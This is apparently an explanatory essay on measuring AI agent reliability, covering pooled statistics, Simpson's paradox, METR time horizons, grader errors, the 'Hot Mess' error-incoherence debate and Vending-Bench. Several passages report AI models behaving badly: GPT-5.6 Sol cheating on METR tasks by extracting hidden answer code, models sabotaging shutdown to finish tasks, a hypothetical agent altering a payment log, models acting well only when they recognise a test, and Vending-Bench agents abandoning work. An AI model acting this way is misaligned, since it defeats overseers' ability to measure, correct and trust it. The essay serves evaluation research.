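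Repeating an identical task is easier than what most companies need, because their customers differ. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes a test with ten different instances of each type of task. One agent succeeded on 78.7% of instances but completed all ten for only 40.6% of task types. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every instance, it would have completed all ten for about 9% of types. Its successes were therefore somewhat concentrated in certain types, but a user could still rely on it for fewer than half of all types. Agents restricted to a set of ready-made tools completed at least one instance for 33% to 55% of types, depending on the model, but did not complete all ten for any type.

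An evaluator can also look for strengths and weaknesses by subject. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares pairs of language models with nearly equal scores. The median gap between them was 1.24 percentage points overall but 4.70 points by subject. Part of the increase is probably noise, since each subject has fewer questions than the whole test.

An agent can behave consistently and still be wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a model that behaved consistently across attempts at a hard question was consistently wrong in 52 of 61 cases. When its behaviour varied, at least one attempt was right in 27 of 69 cases. The paper defines a hard question as one that the models mostly got wrong, so a high share of wrong answers was likely. The result still matters to anyone who treats agreement between repeated runs as confirmation that an answer is right. *A Hierarchical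 Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that ten successes in ten runs do not establish a true success rate of 1, so they don't prove that an agent always completes a given kind of queue.

### What a group's results show about one member

Psychologists have a long-running version of this problem. They usually measure many people once and then apply the results to each person. Peter Molenaar's *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004) argued that this is valid only under the conditions of ergodicity, and called for more study of individuals over time. Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, states two conditions for normally distributed processes:

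- **Homogeneity.** Every person follows exactly the same model, with the same parameters.
- **Stationarity.** The process keeps the same average over time and has no cycles, and the link between two moments depends only on how far apart they are.

The specialist refund agent violates homogeneity, because its success rate differs between kinds of queue. An agent violates stationarity if it makes more mistakes late in a session, or if its developer updates the model halfway through the year. Processes that involve learning also violate stationarity. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) gives the example of students who become less frustrated as they learn to differentiate, so a survey of the whole class on one day doesn't describe any student's progress through the course.

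In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) tested how much this matters. They used six existing datasets in which people had reported their mood many times or researchers had recorded their heart activity. The same data can be analyzed by following one person over many occasions or by comparing many people on one occasion.

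Comparing people on one occasion and following each person over time gave statistically equivalent means for 14 of 15 variables, within 7% of each other. The relationships between variables agreed less well. Among 78 people, the correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure averaged 0.75 when the researchers compared people on one occasion, with a standard deviation of 0.07 between occasions. When they followed each person over time, it averaged 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.23 between people. Across nine such comparisons, the correlations for individuals were 2.09 to 4 times as spread out as those for groups.

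Chance alone can't explain this spread, so the correlation really did differ between people. If everyone had a true correlation of 0.47, estimates from 130 reports per person would have a standard deviation of only about 0.07. Removing the carry-over from one report to the next reduced the measured spread only from 0.23 to 0.22.

Fisher and colleagues also found that raw scores varied on average 7.85 times as much in the individual data as in the group data, but this is weaker evidence. For depressed mood, the standard deviation was 22.0 in the individual data and 2.8 in the group data. Averaging over 78 people would be enough to shrink a spread of 22 to about 2.5, so the ratio seems mostly to come from comparing individuals with averages of many people.

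Adolf and Fried argue in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that group findings can apply to individuals even if a process is not ergodic. If researchers account for what differs between people or changes over time, the findings may hold for people who are alike in those respects. This view is more useful to an evaluator than a strict requirement of ergodicity. If an agent's success rate is the same for all domestic queues, the pooled domestic rate applies to each of them, even if the rate differs for foreign ones. It is hard to know which differences matter, and Adolf and Fried accept that this depends on the phenomenon, the population and the period.

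#### Simpson's paradox

A relationship found in a group can even reverse within its individual members. In an example by Hamaker that Fisher and colleagues repeat, fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have more practice, but each typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. This kind of reversal is called *Simpson's paradox*. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, argue that it is most likely when researchers draw conclusions about one level from data on another. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, studied more than 4,000 young people doing a reaction task and found that some links between brain activity and behaviour changed sign between the group and the individual.

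Suppose the company wants to know whether an agent does better when it looks up the refund policy at the start of a run. The table shows invented results for 2,000 runs.

| Runs in which the agent | Domestic queues completed | Foreign queues completed | All queues completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| looked up the policy | 98 of 100 (98%) | 630 of 900 (70%) | 728 of 1,000 (73%) |
| did not look it up | 855 of 900 (95%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 905 of 1,000 (91%) |

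Runs with a lookup do better within each kind of queue. They do much worse in the pooled data only because the agent usually looks up the policy when the queue is foreign and therefore hard. A company that banned lookups based on the last column would probably make every kind of run worse.

Splitting the data is not always the right fix, and Fisher and colleagues cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl's point that no single correction exists. If the agent labelled a queue as foreign after reading the policy, the lookup would affect which group a run belonged to, and comparing within groups could mislead. The evaluator should split by features fixed before the agent started.

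Pooling can also hide harm. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The pooled analysis found no such effect, but separating the questions by context revealed significant deterioration on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, though here pooling mainly hid an effect rather than reversing it.

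### When one run carries most of the loss

Even if all the tasks are alike, the runs may differ greatly in the harm they do. Suppose a *steady* agent overpays customers by a total of £50 in every run. An *erratic* agent makes no mistakes in 999 runs out of 1,000, and in the other run it empties the £50,000 refund account. Both agents lose an average of £50 per run.

For a company with 5,000 runs a year, the two agents have the same expected cost, but the erratic one has about a 3% chance of losing the company at least £500,000, double the expected cost. A large company might accept either agent, and might even prefer the erratic one if it can insure against the loss. A small trader with 200 runs a year and £30,000 in the bank should choose the steady agent, which costs £10,000 a year. Each year, the erratic agent would probably cost the trader nothing, but it has an 18% chance of causing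 a loss that the trader can't pay.

The mean is also much harder to measure for the erratic agent. A test of 100 runs would usually show no loss. If it included one disaster, the measured mean would be £500 per run, so no test of that size could give a mean close to the true £50.

Percentiles can miss rare disasters. The 99th percentile of the loss is £50 for the steady agent and zero for the erratic one, because the disaster happens in fewer than one run in 100. The mean loss in the worst 1% of runs is more informative, at £50 for the steady agent and £5,000 for the erratic one. Pan and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report tails and severity, and that AI incident registries publish how much each system has been used, so that readers can convert failure counts into rates.

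### The success rate behind a time horizon

METR's time horizon combines results from tasks of very different difficulty. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. On an older set of tasks than the one METR uses now, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%.

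Both values come from one fitted curve, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR uses a logistic curve in the logarithm of the time a person needs, which can be written as

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{a}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $a$ sets how steeply the curve falls. At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so $(t/h_{50})^a=1/4$. With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, $a\approx0.58$. Each doubling of the task length then reduces the odds of success by about a third.

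The curve is shallow, so requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon sharply. Extending the same curve gives about 7 minutes at 90% success and about 7 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is far shorter than any task in METR's test, so it is a poor estimate of what the model can do. A company that needs 99% reliability can't calculate a safe task length from the published horizon and has to test the model on many tasks like its own.

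Two models with the same 50% horizon can also differ greatly at 80%. If Claude Opus 4.5's curve had been steeper, with $a=2$, its 80% horizon would have been nearly two and a half hours. A shallow curve can mean that the model is erratic on tasks of every length, or that the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for the model. So a 50% horizon doesn't show whether the model is closer to the uniform agent or to the specialist.

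The estimates are uncertain too. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

### Runs with a disputed or mistaken grade

The fraction of successful runs depends on what the evaluator counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

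METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, the standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting the cheating runs as failures measures how often the model succeeded within the rules, but it may understate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes measures how often the model got a passing grade, whether or not it cheated. Leaving them out would measure honest ability if the model cheated at random, but it may cheat more on tasks it can't solve. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most useful for estimating the horizon.

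A modest number of disputed runs can change a horizon a lot. Suppose that in 100 runs a model succeeds honestly 60 times, fails honestly 25 times and cheats 15 times. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 71% if the cheating runs are excluded, and 75% if cheating counts as success. Going from 60% to 75% doubles the odds of success. If the odds doubled at every task length and the curve were as shallow as Claude Opus 4.5's, the 50% horizon would more than triple.

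METR doesn't consider any of its three values a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. A company choosing a refund agent would naturally use the standard treatment and fail any run in which the agent alters the payment log to make a queue look finished. The company should also count these runs separately, because they are evidence of how the agent may behave when nobody is checking. METR believes that the prompts and task wording can affect the rate of cheating, so the rate in a test may not carry over to other uses.

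#### Mistakes by the grader

Evaluators often use a language model to grade runs, and its errors are more common on some tasks and agents than on others. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compares automatic graders on recorded runs of web agents. The graders accepted 12.4% of failed runs as successes on tasks that no other agent had solved, compared with 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. They also accepted the strongest agent's failures more often than the weakest agent's.

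Grading errors favor weaker agents in one way, because these agents fail more of the tasks that others can solve, where graders are more lenient. They favor stronger agents in another, because stronger agents' failures are more convincing. The difference in leniency is less certain than it looks. It was about half as strong after the researchers accounted for differences between agents and between the benchmarks that supplied the tasks, and it was then clearly different from zero for only 4 of 15 graders. An evaluator therefore can't assume that one correction for grading errors will suit every agent.

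A passing grade from the same grader can also be trustworthy for one agent and misleading for another. Suppose the grader accepts every real success and a quarter of all failures. An agent that truly succeeds in 90% of runs scores 92.5%, and 97% of its passing grades are correct. An agent that truly succeeds in 30% of runs scores 47.5%, and only 63% of its passing grades are correct. Anyone relying on an individual run needs to know what share of passing grades are correct. Huang found that the source of the labels can also change which system is chosen.

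### What to report beside the mean

Each of these conditions requires a different number. Each breakdown needs its own run count, because a success rate for one kind of task may be based on only a few runs.

| If | report beside the mean |
|---|---|
| success rates differ between tasks | the success rate for each kind of task, and the estimated chance that as many repeats as the user needs all succeed |
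| the agent or its environment changes over time | results by date, by model version and by position in the session |
| groups of runs contain different mixes of tasks | the comparison within each kind of task, split by features fixed before the run |
| losses vary widely between runs | the number of severe losses, the largest loss and the mean loss in the worst 1% of runs |
| users need different success rates | the horizon at each required rate, its interval and the range of task lengths in the test |
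| some grades are disputed or wrong | the score under each treatment, the number of disputed runs, and the grader's error rate for each system on a sample that people have checked |

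## Coherence measured across repeated answers to the same task

Rerunning a failed queue usually helps with the uniform refund agent and never with the specialist, although both have the same success rate. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) developed a measure of this difference, *error-incoherence*. They used it to study whether advanced AI will go wrong by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal. They found that models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer, and concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

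The measure compares separate attempts at the same task, but the paper's conclusion is partly about what a system does within one attempt. Much of the criticism of the paper concerns this mismatch.

### Bias, variance and their ratio

Suppose the correct refund is £50. One agent pays £60 every time, and another pays £40 or £60 with equal probability. Both are always £10 out, so both have a mean squared error of 100. The agent that always pays £60 has an error made entirely of *bias*, because its average payment is £10 too high. The other agent's average payment is correct, so its error is all *variance*, the spread of its payments around their own average. For a payment $x$ and a target $t$,

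$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(x-t)^2]}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[x]-t)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mathbb{E}[x])^2]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Statisticians normally use this formula to study a model that they train many times on different data. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and averaged over its repeated attempts at the same question. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance, pooled over all questions $q_i$:

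$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{error}(q_i)}.$$

A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors on every attempt, and a value of 1 means its errors have no systematic part.

For tasks that an agent passes or fails, the ratio has a simple meaning. If the agent fails task $i$ with probability $q_i$, and a failure counts as 1, then the error is $q_i$, the squared bias is $q_i^2$ and the variance is $q_i(1-q_i)$. Error-incoherence is then

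$$\frac{\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)}{\sum_i q_i},$$

which is the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds where an earlier one failed. It is 0.9 for the uniform agent and 0 for the specialist. This helps a company decide whether to rerun failed jobs. But for a single task the ratio is just $1-q$, the success rate, so any agent that rarely fails a task scores close to 1 on it, whatever its failures look like.

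For multiple-choice questions, the main measure in the paper uses probabilities instead of squared distances. Let $f_\varepsilon$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the options on one attempt, $y$ the distribution that puts everything on the correct option $c^*$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\varepsilon[c^*]\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f_\varepsilon)\big],\qquad \bar f[c]\propto \exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\log f_\varepsilon[c]]\big).$$

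The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance. The average answer $\bar f$ is a geometric mean, calculated by averaging logarithms. Since the logarithm of zero is infinite, Hägele and colleagues add $10^{-12}$ to every probability.

### Longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all models from 2025. They used four kinds of test:

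- **GPQA and MMLU**, multiple-choice tests of graduate-level science and general knowledge. Each model answered every question 30 times, with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and three attempts for each.
- **SWE-bench Verified**, the 500 software bugs mentioned earlier. Each model attempted all of them 30 times, and every unit test (an automatic check on the code) counted as a pass or a fail.
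- **Safety questions** from a collection called Model-Written Evals, for example about whether the model would accept being disconnected. The models answered them both as multiple choice and in their own words.
- **A synthetic task** for small models that they trained themselves.

When questions were grouped by how long each model reasoned on average, or by how many actions it took on SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. The free-text safety questions have no single correct answer, so bias can't be measured for them, but answers usually varied more on questions where the model reasoned longer.

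Models reason longer on hard questions and get more of them wrong, so the trend could be due to difficulty. To check, Hägele and colleagues split each model's attempts at the same question into those shorter and those longer than the median. Error-incoherence was substantially higher among the longer attempts, although accuracy was about the same. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split attempts by number of actions. For models that answer with a single letter, equal accuracy means roughly equal total error, so the longer attempts must have had higher variance, meaning they disagreed with each other more.

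This split removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that reasoning longer causes the disagreement. Critics on LessWrong, an internet forum where people discuss AI risk, suggested that many questions have only one answer that a short argument can support but several that a long one can. Uncertainty could also make a model both reason longer and settle on different answers. If length itself made errors less consistent, larger reasoning budgets, which let a model think for longer, should have raised error-incoherence. In the experiment that varied these budgets, larger ones improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. An evaluator can treat an unusually long attempt as a warning sign, but shouldn't expect a smaller budget to make a model more consistent.

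#### Averaging several attempts

Combining attempts reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times, then averaged its probabilities over groups of $E$ answers. As theory predicts, the variance fell as $1/E$ and the bias stayed the same. Suppose a question has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.9, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. Averaging over groups of nine lowers the variance to 0.1 and the error-incoherence to 0.5. With groups of 32, they fall to about 0.03 and 0.22.

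Only the combined answer improves, so someone who asks the model once still faces the original variance. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for agents acting in the world, because they usually can't go back to the starting state. The refund agent, for example, can't issue a customer nine refunds and then replace them with their average.

### Larger models

Results on model size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as models got larger. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though they describe that trend as noisy. Both bias and variance fell with size, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 was an exception.

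*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the main critique on LessWrong, objects that the abstract emphasised the cases where incoherence rose with model size, although consistency was unchanged or improved with size in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more basic problem with the ratio. When a model answers with a single letter, every other option gets a probability of about $10^{-12}$. If it picks option A in eight attempts out of nine and B in the other, the geometric mean gives A a weight of about $10^{-12/9}\approx0.05$ and B about $10^{-12\times 8/9}\approx 2\times10^{-11}$. After normalisation, almost all the weight is on A. The average answer is therefore nearly the same as the most common answer, so the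 total error is proportional to the share of attempts that are wrong, and the variance to the share that differ from the most common answer.

They scored some invented sets of answers with the paper's own code:

| Correct answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attempts | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 attempt | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 attempts | 3 | 2 | 0.997 |
| 3 attempts | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |

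A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum score, and one that guesses at random scores slightly lower.

When attempts are pooled over the whole test, the ratio is roughly the number of attempts that depart from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 30 questions out of 100 and is right 80% of the time on the other 70. Its error-incoherence is $14/(14+30)$, or 0.32. A large model always gives the same wrong answer to only five questions and is right 90% of the time on the other 95, so its error-incoherence is $9.5/(9.5+5)$, or 0.66. The large model makes a third as many errors and departs from its usual answer less often, but its error-incoherence is about twice as high, because it usually gets right most of the questions that the small model always got wrong.

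Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the open-weight models' answers with four other measures:

- the entropy of the answers, which is higher when they are more spread out;
- how often two attempts at the same question disagree;
- how often an attempt differs from the model's most common answer;
- how often the model gets wrong a question that it usually gets right.

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families. The same was true on GPQA.

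This doesn't make error-incoherence wrong, since Hägele and colleagues state that a model can have a lower error rate and a higher error-incoherence. But "larger models are more incoherent" is a bad description of the result, because the larger open-weight models gave more consistent answers, and variance made up a larger share of their remaining errors on some hard questions. Graham and colleagues reanalysed only multiple-choice answers from open-weight models, so their result doesn't show whether the same is true of long agent runs.

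#### The other evidence on size

Hägele and colleagues also cite a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked the same list by coherence, meaning how well a single set of goals explains an entity's behaviour. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey is evidence about people's impressions, since no one measured repeated attempts.

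In the more informative synthetic task, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate a simple program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a four-dimensional valley. During training, each model predicted the program's next step from recorded positions, and the prediction loss fell smoothly as models grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. The models then took 2,048 steps using their own predictions. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

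They interpret this to mean that a model learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably. The LessWrong critique replies that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, since they got stuck on the way, so it provides little evidence about AI that is capable but has the wrong goal.

The variance here comes from the 4,096 different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same one. The models always chose the most probable next symbol, so a model would follow the same path every time it started from the same point. Still, the experiment illustrates the earlier point about recorded situations. The models' scores on recorded steps improved smoothly, but those scores didn't show what kind of error would dominate once the models acted for themselves.

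### Same score, different runs

Two agents can have the same error-incoherence but behave very differently within a run. Suppose an agent should stay at position 0 for 100 steps, and its error is its squared distance from 0 at the end.

- Agent A chooses a direction at random at the start of the run. It then moves 0.01 in that direction at every step, and ends at +1 or −1.
- Agent B chooses a direction at random at every step and moves 0.1. Each step adds 0.01 to the variance, so after 100 steps the variance is 1.

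Both agents end at 0 on average with a variance of 1, so each has an error of 1 and an error-incoherence of 1. But every run of A holds one course throughout, while B wanders. A third agent, C, could make the same series of 0.1 moves in every run, 55 up and 45 down in a jumbled order. It always ends at +1, so its error-incoherence is 0, though within a run it looks as erratic as B.

| Agent | Where runs end | Error-incoherence | Net distance covered as a share of all movement |
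|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 or −1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | scattered around 0 | 1 | about 8% on average |
| C | always +1 | 0 | 10% |

The last column is a crude measure of within-run consistency. Calculating it requires the record of each run's steps, not just the final positions.

If a run fails when it ends more than 1.5 from the target, A never fails and B fails in about 13% of runs. A does worse in longer runs, because its distance from the target grows in proportion to the number of steps, while B's typical distance grows only with the square root of that number. After 400 steps, A is always 4 away from the target, while B is at least that far away in only about 5% of runs.

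An agent like A is plausible. A language model reads its own earlier output as it works, so a choice it makes almost at random at the start can determine how it handles the rest of the run. The refund agent might read an ambiguous policy as "refund everyone" in half its runs and "refund no one" in the other half, making each run perfectly consistent but wrong.

#### One question that always fails

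Pooling over questions creates a separate problem. Suppose a test has 100 questions. On 99 of them the model has an error of 0.1, all of it variance, and on the last it gives the same wrong answer every time, with an error of 1. In the single-letter format, this is a model that answers 99 questions correctly nine times out of ten and always fails the other, with errors in units of the largest possible error. Its error-incoherence is

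$$\frac{99\times0.1}{99\times0.1+1}=\frac{9.9}{10.9}\approx0.91.$$

On the 99 questions, the model's errors are mostly random, and trying again usually fixes them. The model gets the last question wrong in every run, and that question could be whether to delete a customer's records. An evaluator needs the failure rate for each question to see this difference, because this figure might suggest that trying again will usually fix any of the model's errors.

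Each question also needs many attempts. Hägele and colleagues found that 30 attempts give stable estimates for a whole test but not for each question, because more attempts turn up more rare answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to a question 1% of the time, there is a 74% chance that 30 attempts will not include one.

The ratio counts rare harmful answers as variance, even if they all serve the same purpose. In the blog post that accompanies the paper, Hägele and colleagues describe an error-incoherence of 1 as meaning that errors are random. But in the table above, the model that was right eight times out of nine made its one mistake on B, and it would still get about 1 if all its mistakes in 1,000 attempts were on B. Similarly, a refund agent that pays correctly in 98% of runs and sends the money to the same fraudster in the other 2% has an error-incoherence of 0.98.

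### A common word for a narrow quantity

The first version of the paper called its measure "incoherence". The LessWrong critique argues that this confused readers, because the word normally describes an agent that contradicts itself or doesn't act on its goals. By the paper's definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is highly coherent. A commenter compared the choice of name to a mistake described in the 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity", where researchers name software after a human ability and then announce discoveries about that ability.

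One of the paper's authors replied and agreed with some of the criticism, including that some of the writing overstated the implications for advanced AI. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name and listed two properties the paper had not studied. One is how few errors a model makes. The other, in which Agents A and B differ, is *in-context error consistency*, meaning whether the errors within a single transcript are highly correlated.

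Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a senior author of the paper, later wrote that they had revised the blog post and apologised for its sloppy parts. The revised post clarifies that the measure is the share of error that comes from variance, which is separate from how the overall error changes with ability and from how self-consistent a successful run is. It also says that the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence is inconsistent. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence", but its abstract still says that larger models are "more incoherent" in several settings.

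The new name fixes the definition but doesn't extend the measurement. A later post, *From drift to hot mess failures*, also points out that "coherence" has several meanings and that the paper studied only one of them.

### Several causes in one figure

Even as a measure of consistency between attempts, error-incoherence combines failures that need different fixes. Critics suggested three that could all make an agent's results vary:

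- The agent loses track of an instruction over a long run. The refund agent read the limit of 100 at the start but no longer follows it at step 80. Repeating the limit just before the payment should fix this.
- The agent never looks for information it needs, such as whether the customer has already had a refund. Offering a way to check, and prompting the agent to use it, should help.
- The agent has all the relevant facts and still makes a bad judgement. Neither of the other fixes would change that.

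An evaluator could apply the first two fixes to recorded failures and see which failures disappear. No one in this debate reported doing this, so the claim that lost instructions cause most of the variance remains a guess.

Answers can also vary when nothing has gone wrong, and Graham and colleagues give two reasons. The question may be *ambiguous*, so that a model interprets it differently on different attempts. In one set of experiments, models told to allow a shutdown often sabotaged it to finish their tasks, but in a follow-up study they mostly stopped doing so once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority. A model may also be *indifferent* between the options. In a study that forced models to choose which country's citizens to save, they picked each country with some probability. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

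To rule out these explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had clear-cut answers, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into groups that one person could not sincerely hold together. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in group $k$, the entropy is

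$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions that the model takes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities.

Researchers use such retrained models as stand-ins for an AI with bad goals. They usually report the share of misaligned answers, but the same share could come from a model with one stable bad character or from one that switches between characters at random.

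Graham and colleagues also separated two kinds of variation that the GPQA and MMLU results mix together. They asked each of 20 factual questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip and with a threat. Where answers varied noticeably, they varied much more between attempts at the same wording than between wordings.

Their measure has limits. The researchers chose the questions and acknowledge that their idea of a clear-cut answer may match how developers train commercial models. Retraining also made some of the models worse at mathematics, so lost ability may explain part of the effect. Entropy also averages over answers. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 20 attempts at one question and is consistent on the other 174, its average entropy is only about 0.001. The measure compares whole answers from separate attempts, so it doesn't cover consistency within a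 long run.

### Predicting how advanced AI will fail

The best-supported finding is that 2025 models make less consistent errors in longer attempts, which Hägele and colleagues also call their most robust result. Their extrapolation from this finding to the failures of much more capable systems has weaker support.

If a model had a stable wrong goal and the skill to pursue it, its failures should look alike across attempts, so variation among them is some evidence against such a goal, at least on these tests. But a multiple-choice chemistry question gives a model little opportunity to pursue a goal of its own. Hägele and colleagues also limit their claim to goals that developers did not train for. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve.

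The LessWrong critique describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, but according to the critique, that is no reason to conclude that the model won't coherently act against human interests. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal would differ across copies of the model and over time. As evidence that it would differ over time, he cited the rise of error-incoherence with length.

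The evidence supports his claim about copies but not his claim about time. Suppose agents A and B both start 0.5 away from the target, which gives each a squared bias of 0.25, and error-incoherence rises for both from 0 at the start to 0.8 at step 100. A's rises because it keeps going in one direction within each run, and B's rises because it wanders. We would therefore expect a rising curve from an agent that pursues a goal steadily, if it picks a different goal in each run, as well as from one that wanders.

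Measuring bias and variance would also miss a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because the model would show neither in that test. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a deceptive model fits the framework because it would consistently produce an outcome that people don't want, which is bias, but this requires the evaluator to be able to observe the outcome.

To find out whether an agent acts consistently throughout a run, an evaluator has to record the steps of each run and check whether the errors within it are in the same direction. The run also has to be long enough for an early choice to have consequences, as in Vending-Bench, where a model manages a simulated vending-machine business.

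## Coherence over one long run: simulated businesses and longer tasks

In this section, *coherence* means staying on task over a long run, which requires remembering the goal, the rules and what has already happened. Error-incoherence doesn't measure this, because it compares the results of separate attempts. To study long-run coherence, some researchers put an agent in charge of a simulated business, where each decision is easy but the agent has to make hundreds of them. Others compare success rates on short and long tasks.

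### One vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives language models $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent finds wholesalers on the web and orders products by email. A second agent, which stands in for a human worker, stocks the machine and collects the cash. The business pays a fee of $2 a day, and each action moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours. The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, but it can keep notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the final net worth, counted as cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. The paper ranks models by their mean score over five runs.

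| Who ran the machine | Mean net worth | Worst run | Runs that gained money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 3 of 5 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 4 of 5 |
| One person | $844.05 | $844.05 | 1 of 1 |

Sonnet has by far the highest mean, but o3-mini made a profit more often. Sonnet's mean combines two runs that gained nothing, ending between $476 and $500, with three that must have averaged about $3,375.

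The worst score is also a poor measure of how badly a run went. Sonnet's worst run sold nothing, yet it scored over $100 higher than o3-mini's worst. An agent that sells nothing loses only the daily fee, and the clock stops when the agent stops using its tools.

#### How a run derailed

In the run that ended at $476, Sonnet believed that its order had arrived when it hadn't, so its instructions to stock the machine produced errors. It also mistakenly thought the rules would end the business after ten days without sales. It searched for a nonexistent support team, sent urgent emails to imaginary executives and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, Sonnet reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. By message 391 it was refusing to continue because the business was "dead", but the run continued until message 1,076.

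Backlund and Petersson found that most derailments began with the same misunderstanding. A supplier's email gives an expected delivery date, and the agent assumes on that morning that the goods are there, although they may arrive later in the day. A person would simply wait or check again, but the models reacted in other ways:

- In its worst run, o3-mini began typing its commands as ordinary text, which did nothing, and continued like this for about 1,300 messages.
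- Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action, although the products had arrived.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later it noticed the date on an email, realised that the goods had come after its attempt to stock them, and began selling again.

In most of these runs, one early error shaped hundreds of later messages. Like Agent A in the previous section, these runs stuck to one course of action, so comparing only their final results would count consistent errors as variance. Grading single messages would miss both o3-mini's failure and the 81 turns of waiting described earlier.

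#### Whether memory was the cause

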